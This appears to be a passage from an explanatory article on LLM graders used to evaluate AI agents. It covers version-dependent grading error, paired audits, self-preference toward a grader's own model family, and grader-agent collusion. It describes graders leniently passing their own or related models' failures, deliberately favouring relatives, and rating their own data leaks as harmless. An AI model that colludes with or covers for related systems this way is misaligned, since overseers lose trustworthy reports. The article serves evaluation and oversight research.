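When two models are nearly tied, a shared correction can create a false winner even if the grader's error rates on them look similar, because the labels may be too few to detect a small difference in those rates. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no statistically clear difference in Youden's index between the two models, and their true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

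### Evidence from successive versions of agents

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, September 2026) measured how much this matters for agents by keeping each grader fixed and comparing its verdicts with outcomes that did not depend on a grader.

The main part uses 35 public submissions of mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent that developers have run with many models. Li took their code changes for 250 issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, where the repositories' own tests determine whether a change solves the issue. Before collecting any verdicts, Li picked 20 pairs of successive model versions from the submissions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol then each judged the changes from the issue and the code alone, giving 60 comparisons, one for each pair and grader.

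Li repeated the analysis on two other kinds of work. In τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk, four graders judged GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 155 tasks, and the final state of the database determined success. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) supplied 1,106 web-agent trajectories from four agents, with labels from experts and verdicts from 15 existing graders.

| | Coding | Airline service | Retail service | Web |
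|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with detectable version-dependent error | 32 of 60 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 90 |
| Average error of raw comparisons, in points | 3.8 | about 7 | about 11 | 4.3 |
| Average error with reused error rates, in points | 19.5 | 28 | 46 | 6.7 |

On coding, reusing the old version's error rates made the comparison less accurate in 59 of the 60 cases. Some of the added error came from using poor graders. Their median Youden's indices were between 0.19 and 0.38, and dividing by such a small number magnifies chance errors. To separate this effect from that of differences between versions, Li simulated graders whose mistakes depended on the task but not on the version. Reusing error rates made the average error 1.7 times as large with the simulated graders, compared with 5.2 times with the real ones, so mistakes that depend on the version seem to explain most of the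 added error. The increase also varied between graders. With Claude Opus 5.5, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the part it completed before becoming unavailable.

Graders also accepted a larger share of the failures of better coding agents. On the same issues, they accepted failed changes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the share of its failures that graders accepted averaged 0.82, and it was 0.94 in a follow-up with eight configurations of OpenHands on the same 250 issues. These are associations among public agents that differ in many ways, so they don't prove that improving an agent causes graders to miss more of its failures. But a company usually compares a new version with a weaker old one, and in that case the pattern makes the improvement look larger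 than it is. Raw scores overstated the change from old to new by 2.8 points on average. The overstatement would have been larger, but the graders' errors also made true gains look smaller.

Graders accepted more of the web agents' failures on tasks that other agents had solved, but on coding tasks the relationship was strongly reversed. The web result is what we would probably see if stronger agents failed by smaller margins, but the coding result counts against that explanation. Li also tested whether agents' closing messages persuade graders, by adding an agent's own message to the code change in a randomized experiment. The share of failures accepted changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, which chance could easily explain. Longer records may have more effect. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), graders seemed to take long, complex series of tool calls as a sign that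 the agent had finished, whether or not the calls had changed anything. Nobody yet has a rule for predicting which failures a grader will accept.

Raw scores still ranked the 35 coding agents fairly well, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with the true order, but they were less reliable for deciding on a release. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the grader's interval showed an improvement that the tests couldn't confirm, and in three it missed one that the tests confirmed. In one pair, the tests put the new version 0.4 points behind, while two graders put it 8 and 9.6 points ahead. However, Li's simulated graders disagreed with the tests even more often, because shrinkage hides real improvements. The number of wrong decisions therefore isn't evidence of version-dependent error, though those decisions would harm a company either way.

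*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found a similar limit with 25 customer-service agents. Its grader's ranking was nearly right overall, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' true success rates were within 10 points of each other, the grader ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for wider gaps. Averaging four graders didn't reduce this error rate, because they tended to get the same pairs wrong. Declining to rank pairs whose score differences could be due to chance reduced the error rate to 15%.

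The most striking error in Li's study came from τ-bench. On retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's according to the database check, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1. One cause was a rule in the shop's policy against calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it in fewer than half of its successful ones. The database check does not test for this rule. When GPT-6 Sol rejected conversations that the database check had counted as successful, it cited the rule in nearly a third of Claude's and none of GPT-4o's.

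GPT-6 Sol's instructions were to check that the agent followed the policy, which is a stricter standard than the database check, so its rejections of those conversations were arguably correct. The clinic company could likewise mistake a difference in standards for grader error if its grader applied the whole rubric while its staff only checked whether the reminders went out on time.

Li's study has important limits. The coding agents share one basic design, and the graders were given only the issue and the code change, so graders that can run code might do better. Tests also sometimes fail a correct change. GPT-5.5, given the developers' own solution, disagreed with the tests on 41 of 175 changes that had failed them but that most graders had accepted. These disagreements were not more common for stronger agents, so test errors probably don't explain the pattern. However, no human engineer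 has checked these changes, and the underlying verdicts aren't public.

A developer with many past models can also use human evaluations of them to estimate how wrong an automatic rater is likely to be about a new one. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) does this with data on 74 models and 280,737 comparisons. The method requires the new model to be like a random draw from the same group as the old ones, which is doubtful if graders become more lenient as agents improve. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) adjusts for differences between models, but it still needs past human comparisons, and more grading can't remove the uncertainty in those. The clinic company has only one earlier version, so neither method would help it much.

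### Why an anchor set misses this error

Many companies keep an anchor set, a fixed set of human-labeled past work that the grader rescores from time to time. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) explains that since the work and its labels never change, the grader must have changed if the gap between its scores and the labels shifts by more than chance. This helps companies catch unannounced updates to the grading model.

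For the same reason, an anchor set can't reveal a grading error that comes from the new agent's work. In the clinic company's example, the grader is the same before and after the upgrade. It still accepts 20% of the failures in the anchor set, because the old agent produced them. It accepts 35% of the new agent's failures, but none of those are in the set. The company would see steady results on the anchor set and the judged rate rise from 62% to 68%, and would naturally conclude that the agent had improved.

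Adding the new version's failures to the set helps only after people have labeled them, and by then the company already has the labels it needs to compare the two versions. The next version may fail in yet another way.

### Auditing both versions on the same cases

To compare versions reliably, the company needs labels on current work from both. It can take a random sample of recent cases, restore each clinic's account to its original state in a test copy, and let both versions handle every case, so that neither gets easier ones. Staff then label both results by the rubric without knowing which version produced which.

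Suppose the company runs both versions on 400 cases and labels 160 of them. Both versions succeed on 80 and both fail on 48. Only the new version succeeds on 18, and only the old one on 14. The cases where both versions had the same result give no evidence about which is better. The new version is ahead by 4 cases out of 160, or 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −4.5 to +9.5 points.

The grader has scored all 400 cases, so the company can add its verdicts through a method called prediction-powered inference. Let $H$ be the difference between the versions on one case according to people (1, 0 or −1) and $Z$ the difference according to the grader. The estimate is

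$$\hat D = \lambda\,\bar Z_{all} + \left(\bar H_{audit} - \lambda\,\bar Z_{audit}\right)$$

where the bars are averages and $\lambda$ sets how much the grader counts. Suppose the grader puts the new version 6 points ahead on all 400 cases and 7.5 points ahead on the 160 labeled ones. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the estimate is 1.8 + (2.5 − 2.25), or about 2 points. The grader's leaning toward the new version cancels out because it appears in both $Z$ terms. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, an estimate of this kind is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the grader is biased.

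The grader saves few labels, though. In Jiapeng Li's simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, the interval was 14.9 points wide with labels alone and 14.2 with the grader added, about 5% narrower. Giving the grader full weight ($\lambda = 1$) widened it to 19.8. On web agents, the best weight narrowed the interval by 13%. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where they differ. The coding graders were worse at judging those tasks, and the median correlation between $Z$ and $H$ was only 0.21.

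Using the grader's verdicts to choose which tasks to label didn't reliably help either. When Jiapeng Li labeled more of the coding tasks on which the grader preferred one version, the interval was 15.0 points wide. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human-labeled sample organized by the automatic scores, and adding corrections only if they are worth their full cost. A plain random sample is probably good enough for the clinic company. The company can use the grader to decide which new versions to audit.

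The company should fix the number of cases before it starts, because stopping as soon as the result looks good would make the interval misleading. If $d$ is the share of cases on which the versions' outcomes differ and $\Delta$ is the difference the company wants to detect, it needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(d-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

labeled cases for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With $d$ at 0.20, that is about 150 cases for a difference of 10 points and 620 for a difference of 5. Each case means two results to label. At the 12 minutes per label that Peng and colleagues needed, 150 cases would take 60 hours and 620 would take about 250. Jiapeng Li suggests 40 cases as a rough minimum, since the intervals were too narrow in smaller audits that also used the labels to choose $\lambda$.

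Managers should also decide beforehand what result would justify a release. Suppose the new version costs half as much to run and they would accept a loss of up to 5 points. The interval from −4.5 to +9.5 just rules out a bigger loss, so they can release it, provided the audit found no leaks of patient data. If the new version costs more and is worth buying only if it gains at least 5 points, the same interval doesn't show a gain that large, and they should keep the old version or pay for a larger audit.

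## How far graders favor work from their own model family

Auditing both versions matters even more when they run on models from different developers. If the clinic company's old agent and its grader both run on model A, and the new agent runs on model B, the grader may score the old agent's failures more leniently because its own model produced them. Self-preference is a grader's tendency to overrate its own outputs more than those of unrelated models. Some graders also favor sibling models, meaning other models from the same family, such as Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet.

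### Telling favoritism from quality and leniency

A grader may prefer its own work because that work is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had models choose between their own answer and another model's on questions with known answers. On math problems where only one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

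Even the 86% may not all be favoritism, because a model that got a problem wrong may be unable to judge any answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer to a better one 62% of the time, and other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time. Only the 19-point difference is evidence of self-preference. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this control removed about 90% of the measured effect.

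Differences in answer quality can also distort comparisons between families. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four older families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. They first compared each grader's support for its own family with its support for the others, but this mostly measured which family wrote better answers. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi looked unbiased. When they instead compared how different graders treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points.

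Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a ratio suited to yes-or-no criteria:

$$R = \frac{a_{own}}{\bar a_{unrelated}}$$

Here $a_{own}$ is the grader's false acceptance rate on its own failures, and $\bar a_{unrelated}$ is the average of its rates for each model outside its family. For example, if a grader accepts 30% of its own failures and an average of 15% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 2. A grader that accepts 60% of every model's failures is lenient but has a ratio of 1. Good work doesn't raise the ratio, because the ratio is calculated only from failures.

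The numerator of the sibling ratio is the average rate at which the grader accepts failures by the other models in its family. If the invented grader accepts 24% of its siblings' failures, its sibling ratio is 1.6.

The ratio of false acceptance rates doesn't show how much a score changes. If two agents both fail 40% of cases, false acceptance rates of 30% and 15% give the agent with the higher rate an undeserved advantage of 6 points. Rates of 3% and 1.5% give it only 0.6 points, though the ratio is still 2.

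### Twelve models grading one another

Pombal and colleagues tested whether graders still show favoritism when they give yes-or-no verdicts on narrow criteria, which seem to leave little room for it. They had 12 models from five families produce single responses and then grade all the responses, including their own. The study doesn't cover long agent trajectories.

They used three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". They took 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and turned 5,685 tests into criteria, so running the code showed which verdicts were right. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations with human-written criteria, many of them subjective.

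The table shows results for seven of the graders. All columns except the last are for code.

| Grader | Own failures accepted | Unrelated models' failures accepted | Ratio | Sibling ratio | Ratio on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 11.91 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 8.95 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.90 |
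| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 | 1.27 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.12 |

On code, eight of the 12 graders had ratios clearly above 1. The exceptions were the two larger Gemma models and the two larger Qwen models. On IFEval, 11 graders had ratios above 1, but none exceeded 1.5 and only two of the differences were statistically significant. GPT-5's IFEval ratio of 1.47 is based on only seven false acceptances.

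GPT-5's ratio on code is as high as 20 mainly because it rarely accepted other models' failed code. It wrongly accepted 128 of its own 337 failures (38%). Claude Haiku accepted the same share of its own failures, but it also accepted 22% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio is only 1.71. GPT-5 also had few failures, so its false acceptances raised its own pass rate by only about 2.3 points, compared with an average of 0.4 for unrelated models. Haiku's false acceptances raised its own pass rate by 7.0 points and the others' by 4.6. Leaving false rejections aside, Haiku therefore gave itself a slightly bigger advantage (2.4 points) than GPT-5 did (1.8 points).

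Better models also tend to make subtler mistakes, which any grader might miss. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from solutions that the 12 graders judged with less than 70% accuracy on average, compared with 19% of Gemma 4B's. When Pombal and colleagues compared only solutions of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in four of five groups. The ratio was zero in the easiest group because GPT-5 accepted none of its own failures there.

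They also compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 accepted its own failures 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet's and 12 times as often as Qwen 235B's. Each comparison used fewer than 250 tests, and the interval for Claude runs from 3 to 13, but the effect is still clear. The evidence is weaker for GPT-oss-120B, whose ratio fell to between 1 and 2 in two of the harder groups, where the intervals included 1.

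### Medical conversations and a vote as the reference

HealthBench has no program to check the graders' verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five graders, one from each family. They measured the bias in points by taking the gap between a grader's score for a model and the majority vote's score, then subtracting the grader's average gap across all 12 models to remove general leniency.

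GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, which could easily change a ranking of leading models. Gemma 4B, the smallest Gemma, gave itself a bonus of 10.9 points and the two larger Gemma models 8.5 and 5.8. It seems to favor its own family and not just weak models, because it gave the two Llama models only 1.6 and 0.5 points, though both did worse than Gemma 4B on the benchmark. A poor grader may pull all scores toward the middle, but that would have helped the Llama models too.

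GPT-5 scored GPT-oss-120B, a model from its own family, 1.5 points too low, even though it accepted that model's failures 1.37 times as often as those of unrelated models. The ratio counts only false acceptances, so a grader can have a high ratio and still underrate a model by rejecting too much of its good work.

Some graders showed the reverse of self-preference. The two Llama models had ratios of 0.80 and 0.71, meaning they were harder on their own failures than on other models'. Claude Haiku's ratio was 0.90, but it rose to 1.13 when the comparison included only models of similar quality. The same change lowered Qwen 235B's ratio from 1.12 to 0.95. GPT-5's fell too, but only to 1.38, so its bias is less sensitive to the choice of comparison.

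The vote probably hides some of the bias because each grader's own family helps decide which verdicts are right. When Pombal and colleagues left that family out of the vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. The other graders' ratios barely changed.

Using a vote among models as the reference may also make the models that voted look more accurate. Qwen 235B voted and agreed with the result 94% of the time, while GPT-5 did not vote and agreed 86% of the time. On code, where tests determine the correct answer, GPT-5 was right 97% of the time and Qwen 235B only 65%. The tasks are very different, so this is only weak evidence, but a company that wants to measure self-preference should use human labels as the reference if it can.

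On HealthBench, self-preference was also slightly stronger on criteria that describe a fault, and noticeably stronger in conversations about emergency referrals. The clinic company's criterion about unexplained technical terms describes a fault, so it is a reasonable one to check first.

### Smaller effects and contrary findings

Self-preference doesn't appear in every family. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had people and nine models score 5,364 answers, then fitted a regression that, in simplified form, is

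$$\text{score} = \delta + \beta S + \gamma\,[\text{own}] + \lambda\,[\text{sibling}]$$

$S$ is the average human score, $\delta$ is the grader's general leniency, and $\beta$ is how closely the grader's scores follow human scores. $\gamma$ measures self-preference and $\lambda$ measures family preference. The bracket for $\gamma$ is 1 if the answer came from the grader itself, the bracket for $\lambda$ is 1 if it came from a sibling, and each is 0 otherwise.

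The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, and the GPT and Claude graders also favored answers from other models in their families. Llama and Mistral graders showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The self-preference was around 0.02 on a scale that ran up to 1. This is small, but the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was small too. The human raters often disagreed about small differences in quality. These models are also old now.

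Newer models still show this bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other graders did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias appeared with and without a rubric, and it was about half as large in simulated conversations with patients. The study compared graders with each other rather than with doctors, so a grader that was right about its own answer would also look biased. Ranking may also produce more favoritism than scoring against a rubric, since Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference on IFEval when graders chose between two outputs than when they judged criteria.

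The results for agents are mixed. In Bodhwani and colleagues' study of customer-service agents, a Claude grader rated Claude agents higher than a GPT grader did, and the difference between the two graders' scores was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents on a seven-point scale. The two graders still ranked the agents in nearly the same order. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which tested how agents handle complaints, found that each of its four graders favored its own family most. GPT-5 favored its own family the least strongly of the four, so its large ratio on code doesn't predict how it would grade customer-service agents.

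A test's design can leave little room for favoritism. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade 17 models, including itself, on whether they abstained at the right times. The grader only had to classify the agent's final message as refusing or going ahead, and on about half the tasks a program also checked the agent's actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first, but that alone doesn't show that the grader was impartial.

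*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions hidden in files can hijack an agent. On 2,996 trajectories that three graders all judged, GPT-4o-mini was only 2.4 points more lenient toward its own family. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studied an agent that maintains software documentation, found a same-family grader less favorable than a panel from other families on one measure. The grader alone preferred the agent's answer in 4 of 192 pairs, and the panel alone preferred it in 48. On a smaller test of answers before and after the agent's repairs, the same-family grader was more favorable than the panel. Jiapeng Li's results on families were also mixed.

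Self-preference may grow when the grader has to work out the answer for itself. This explanation fits many of these results, but nobody has tested it directly. A grader can check whether a text contains commas or whether a message refuses a request just by reading it. To decide whether code passes a test without running it, the grader has to reason through the code, and if it misread the problem when writing the solution, it may misread it again when grading. This would explain why the ratios were so much larger on code than on IFEval, though both have objective criteria.

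### Recognition, familiar wording and shared training data

A grader might favor its own work because it recognizes it. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight graders to guess which outputs were their own. On code, the combined ratio was 1.88 for their own outputs that they recognized and 0.72 for those they didn't. On the other two benchmarks, the difference was smaller. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the bias, because a model may be more likely to claim an output that it already thinks is good. Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the authors' names slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 places, which is hard to explain if knowing the author is the main cause. (When the conversation presents the work as the grader's own, self-attribution bias is a separate risk.)

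Familiar wording is another possible cause. Language models assign a probability to each successive word, and a grader may prefer text it can easily predict. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, graders assigned about twice as much probability to each word-sized piece of their own family's answers as to each piece of other families' answers. When the researchers controlled for this in their regression, the estimated family effect shrank by 61% but did not disappear. They describe this as an association, not a proven cause. Pombal and colleagues found less support for the idea. On code, the ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to the graders.

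Length may contribute too. On code, the ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a grader's own outputs to 5.32 for the longest. Longer outputs are probably harder to check. But Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that controlling for length barely changed their estimates.

Graders may also favor models trained on their outputs, as they did in *Preference Leakage*, a 2025 study that Pombal and colleagues cite. If this bias is common, choosing a grader from a different brand doesn't guarantee that it is unrelated to the model it grades, since developers often train new models on the outputs of existing ones. Companies usually can't check for such a link because developers rarely disclose all their training data. Pombal and colleagues also say it is an open question how to measure relatedness between models.

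### What reduces the bias

Self-preference can't affect a criterion that a program checks, such as whether code passes its tests, so the clinic company needs a less biased grader only for its other criteria.

Using a grader from another family can help a lot if that grader is good. On code, Claude Sonnet accepted 30% of its own failures, while GPT-5 accepted only about 6% of Sonnet's, partly because GPT-5 is a more accurate grader in general. A weak grader from another family can be worse than a strong one from the same family. Gemma 3 27B accepted 51% of unrelated models' failures, while GPT-5 accepted 38% of its own. Anthropic's Outcomes feature uses the same model for the grader and the agent, so a company that uses it should consider checking some of the finished work with a strong grader from another family.

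A panel of graders from several model families reduces the effect of each member's bias. Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five graders, one per family, and compared the panel's ratio on each member's work with that member's own ratio.

| Work from | Member's own ratio on code | Panel's ratio on code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
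| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

On IFEval, the panel had no statistically clear effect on any member's ratio. GPT-5's drop from 20 to 4 is also hard to interpret, because the ratio can fall if the panel accepts fewer of GPT-5's failures or if it accepts more of the other models' failures. The second is quite possible, since three of the panel's members were much less accurate on code than GPT-5. Pombal and colleagues report the panel's ratios but not its acceptance rates, so the table doesn't show how many more bad solutions the panel caught.

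It is also unclear what makes a good panel. Pombal and colleagues say accurate members matter most, followed by a variety of model families. But their supporting regression predicts the average of the members' ratios, not the panel's ratio. It also associates greater accuracy with more self-preference. *CoEval* (2026), which presents a method for ranking models without labeled data, reports that a panel's composition matters more than its size.

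Even mixed panels can share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine graders from seven families provided about as much information as two independent graders, and the panel did no better than its best member. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found the same for a majority vote of five graders. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues' panel of three agreed with people much more closely (a kappa of 0.92) than GPT-4o-mini did alone (0.53). Mixing families is therefore most useful when the alternative is a single weak or closely related grader.

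Dropping the criteria on which graders disagree most also lowered self-preference on IFEval, where it was already low. A company that does this may no longer be grading work against part of its goals document.

Studies appear to disagree on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that graders chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step, and less often still when they reasoned at length. Pombal and colleagues found no such benefit on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 with low reasoning effort and 1.60 with high. Claude Sonnet's rose from 0.98 at its default setting to 1.63 with high effort, even though its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results, and self-preference rose in some Qwen models.

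The first two studies may both be right, because they measure different things. Chen, Wei and colleagues counted how often a grader wrongly chose its own answer, while Pombal and colleagues divided a similar rate by the rate for unrelated models. If reasoning cuts the hypothetical grader's false acceptances from 30% to 16% on its own failed work and from 15% to 5% on unrelated models' failed work, it makes fewer mistakes on both, but the ratio rises from 2 to 3.2. More reasoning is still worth using if it makes the grader more accurate, but it won't necessarily make a comparison between two families fairer.

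With human labels, a company can also estimate the bias and subtract it, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest. They found that the bias varied between qualities such as factual correctness and faithfulness to a source, so the company would need a separate estimate for each criterion. These estimates require many labels. The clinic company would need about 120 labeled failures from its own agent and another 120 from an agent on an unrelated model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false acceptance rates of 30% and 15%.

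A company with only one agent can skip measuring self-preference. It can run two or three candidate graders on the labeled replies it already has and choose the one that passes the fewest bad replies without rejecting too many good ones. Self-preference matters more when the company compares agents from different developers, and it then needs labeled work from each.

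## When leniency becomes collusion between grader and agent

People sometimes call it collusion when a grader keeps passing bad work from its own model family. The word covers three different problems. The grader may be lenient because the conversation presents the work as the grader's own. It may share the agent's mistaken belief and so miss the fault. Or it may detect the fault and pass the work anyway because a copy of itself or a related model produced it, which is the only one of the three that is collusion in the ordinary sense.

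The clinic company can tell these problems apart by grading the same bad work several times and changing one thing each time. Suppose it takes 100 replies that its staff have marked as failing and grades each in four ways. The table uses invented figures to show how many a grader with only one of the problems would accept.

| How the company grades the replies | Lenient toward work presented as its own | Shares the agent's mistakes | Deliberately favors relatives |
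|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own conversation | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| In a fresh context, under the name of the grader's own model | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| In a fresh context, under the name of another developer's model | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| In a fresh context, with a grader from another family | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A fresh context removes the first problem, and changing the name removes the third. If neither makes a difference but a grader from another model family accepts fewer bad replies, the original grader probably shares the agent's mistakes.

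Real results will be harder to interpret. A grader may recognize the style of a model from its own family even under a false name. A grader from another family may accept fewer bad replies only because it is stricter, so the company should also check how many good replies that grader rejects. A name can also affect scores for reasons other than a grader favoring its own family.

### Work that appears to be the grader's own

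Self-attribution bias is a grader's tendency to rate the same work higher when the conversation presents it as the grader's own. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested ten models for it. In one experiment, a model wrote patches (code changes) for real software issues and rated each one for correctness. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers varied where the patch appeared in the conversation.

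| Where the patch appeared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a user's message in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In the model's own previous message | 0.92 |
| In the same response as the rating | 0.89 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A grader that guesses scores 0.5. When the model rated patches in a new conversation, it put about 1 in 100 such pairs in the wrong order, compared with 11 in 100 when it rated the patch in the same response. It did worse in the same response because its ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones.

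The 0.99 is surprisingly high. Jiapeng Li's graders were much worse at telling good patches from bad ones on similar issues, so the drop is probably more informative than the level.

In a simulation where a model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but rated the same leak 0 when it was its own earlier action. Large changes in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. This matters for the clinic company's gate because the agent would be judging whether its own actions had exposed patient data.

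Merely naming the author had little effect. When Khullar and colleagues showed graders insecure patches in a fresh context, average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the grader, another model or nobody as the author. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget also had no consistent effect on the bias.

Names may matter more when the criteria are subjective. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 and then rate such selections from 1 to 7 for qualities like originality. The graders gave a selection 0.43 points more on average when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited "another language model", regardless of the selection's actual source. On research proposals, the overall difference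 was about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but the label "your own" slightly lowered the scores for feasibility.

These results don't conflict much with those of Khullar and colleagues. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of a seven-point scale, and half a point out of 10 is 5%, so both studies are consistent with a small effect. Chae and colleagues also found that most graders marked work down when the prompt credited another model, so a company that wants a neutral rating should leave the author out of the prompt rather than credit another model.

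### Testing the grader on the work it will grade

Companies often test a grader on stored examples, many of them from other models, and self-attribution bias would often not show up in such a test. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as Claude's own. The lower figures seem to come from GPT-5 rating its own patches, so comparing them with the 0.99 involves a different grader as well. But Khullar and colleagues also had all ten models rate one another's patches, and the ratings rose mainly when a model rated its own. Seven of the ten models rated essays they hadn't written more harshly when the prompt presented the essays as theirs.

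The clinic company might try to save money by asking the agent, at the end of each case, whether its reply meets the rubric. The company would need to test this question on the agent's own replies, in the conversations where the agent wrote them. If it tested the question on another model's old replies instead, it could measure an AUROC of 0.99 but get closer to 0.9 in use.

It would be simpler to grade in a separate context window, as Outcomes does. The grader still needs the trajectory for the gate, but the company only has to paste it into the new conversation as a record to examine, so that it no longer appears as the grader's own past. Khullar and colleagues consider this bias relatively easy to avoid for that reason. They didn't study long multi-turn conversations, so nobody knows how large the bias becomes after hours of work.

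A fresh context doesn't make a poor reviewer good. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model look for them. It found 27% of the errors in a fresh session and 28% in a single review in the original session. It reported fewer false errors in the fresh session, but overall performance did not differ significantly. A second review in the original session did significantly worse than the fresh one.

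Song's first version also reported a clear advantage over the single review, but that advantage disappeared after Song excluded a run with unverifiable records. The planted errors weren't the model's own mistakes, which may be why the original session did so little harm.

The surrounding conversation can also affect graders in different ways. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six graders rate identical answers with and without the discussion that had influenced the answers, and the graders reacted in opposite directions. The clinic company can grade 100 labeled replies both ways with its own grader to see which verdicts change and whether they become more accurate.

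### Mistakes that grader and agent share

Suppose the clinic company serves a practice with branches in Boston and Madrid. In spring, the United States changes its clocks two or three weeks before Spain does. If the agent sets both branches to change on the same day, the Madrid reminders go out at the wrong hour until Spain changes its clocks too. A grader that makes the same mistake about the dates will approve the fix. It would approve the same reply from any other model, so a fresh context or a different name won't correct the error.

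A grader from another family might know better. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open models on nine sets of problems with known answers. They measured how much a grader helps with

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - \text{accuracy}$$

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are right and accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. In an earlier example, the clinic company's agent succeeded in 60% of cases and 87% of the accepted replies were good, a gain of 27 points. If the grader shared more of the agent's mistakes and accepted half of the failures instead of a fifth, only 73% of the accepted replies would be good, and the gain would fall to 13 points.

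Gains from checking were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why self-checking helped so little. Some newer models already check their work while solving a problem (Qwen3 did so in 96% of its outputs), which leaves fewer mistakes for a second check to find. The two explanations are compatible, since the mistakes that remain after a model checks its own work are the ones it has trouble seeing.

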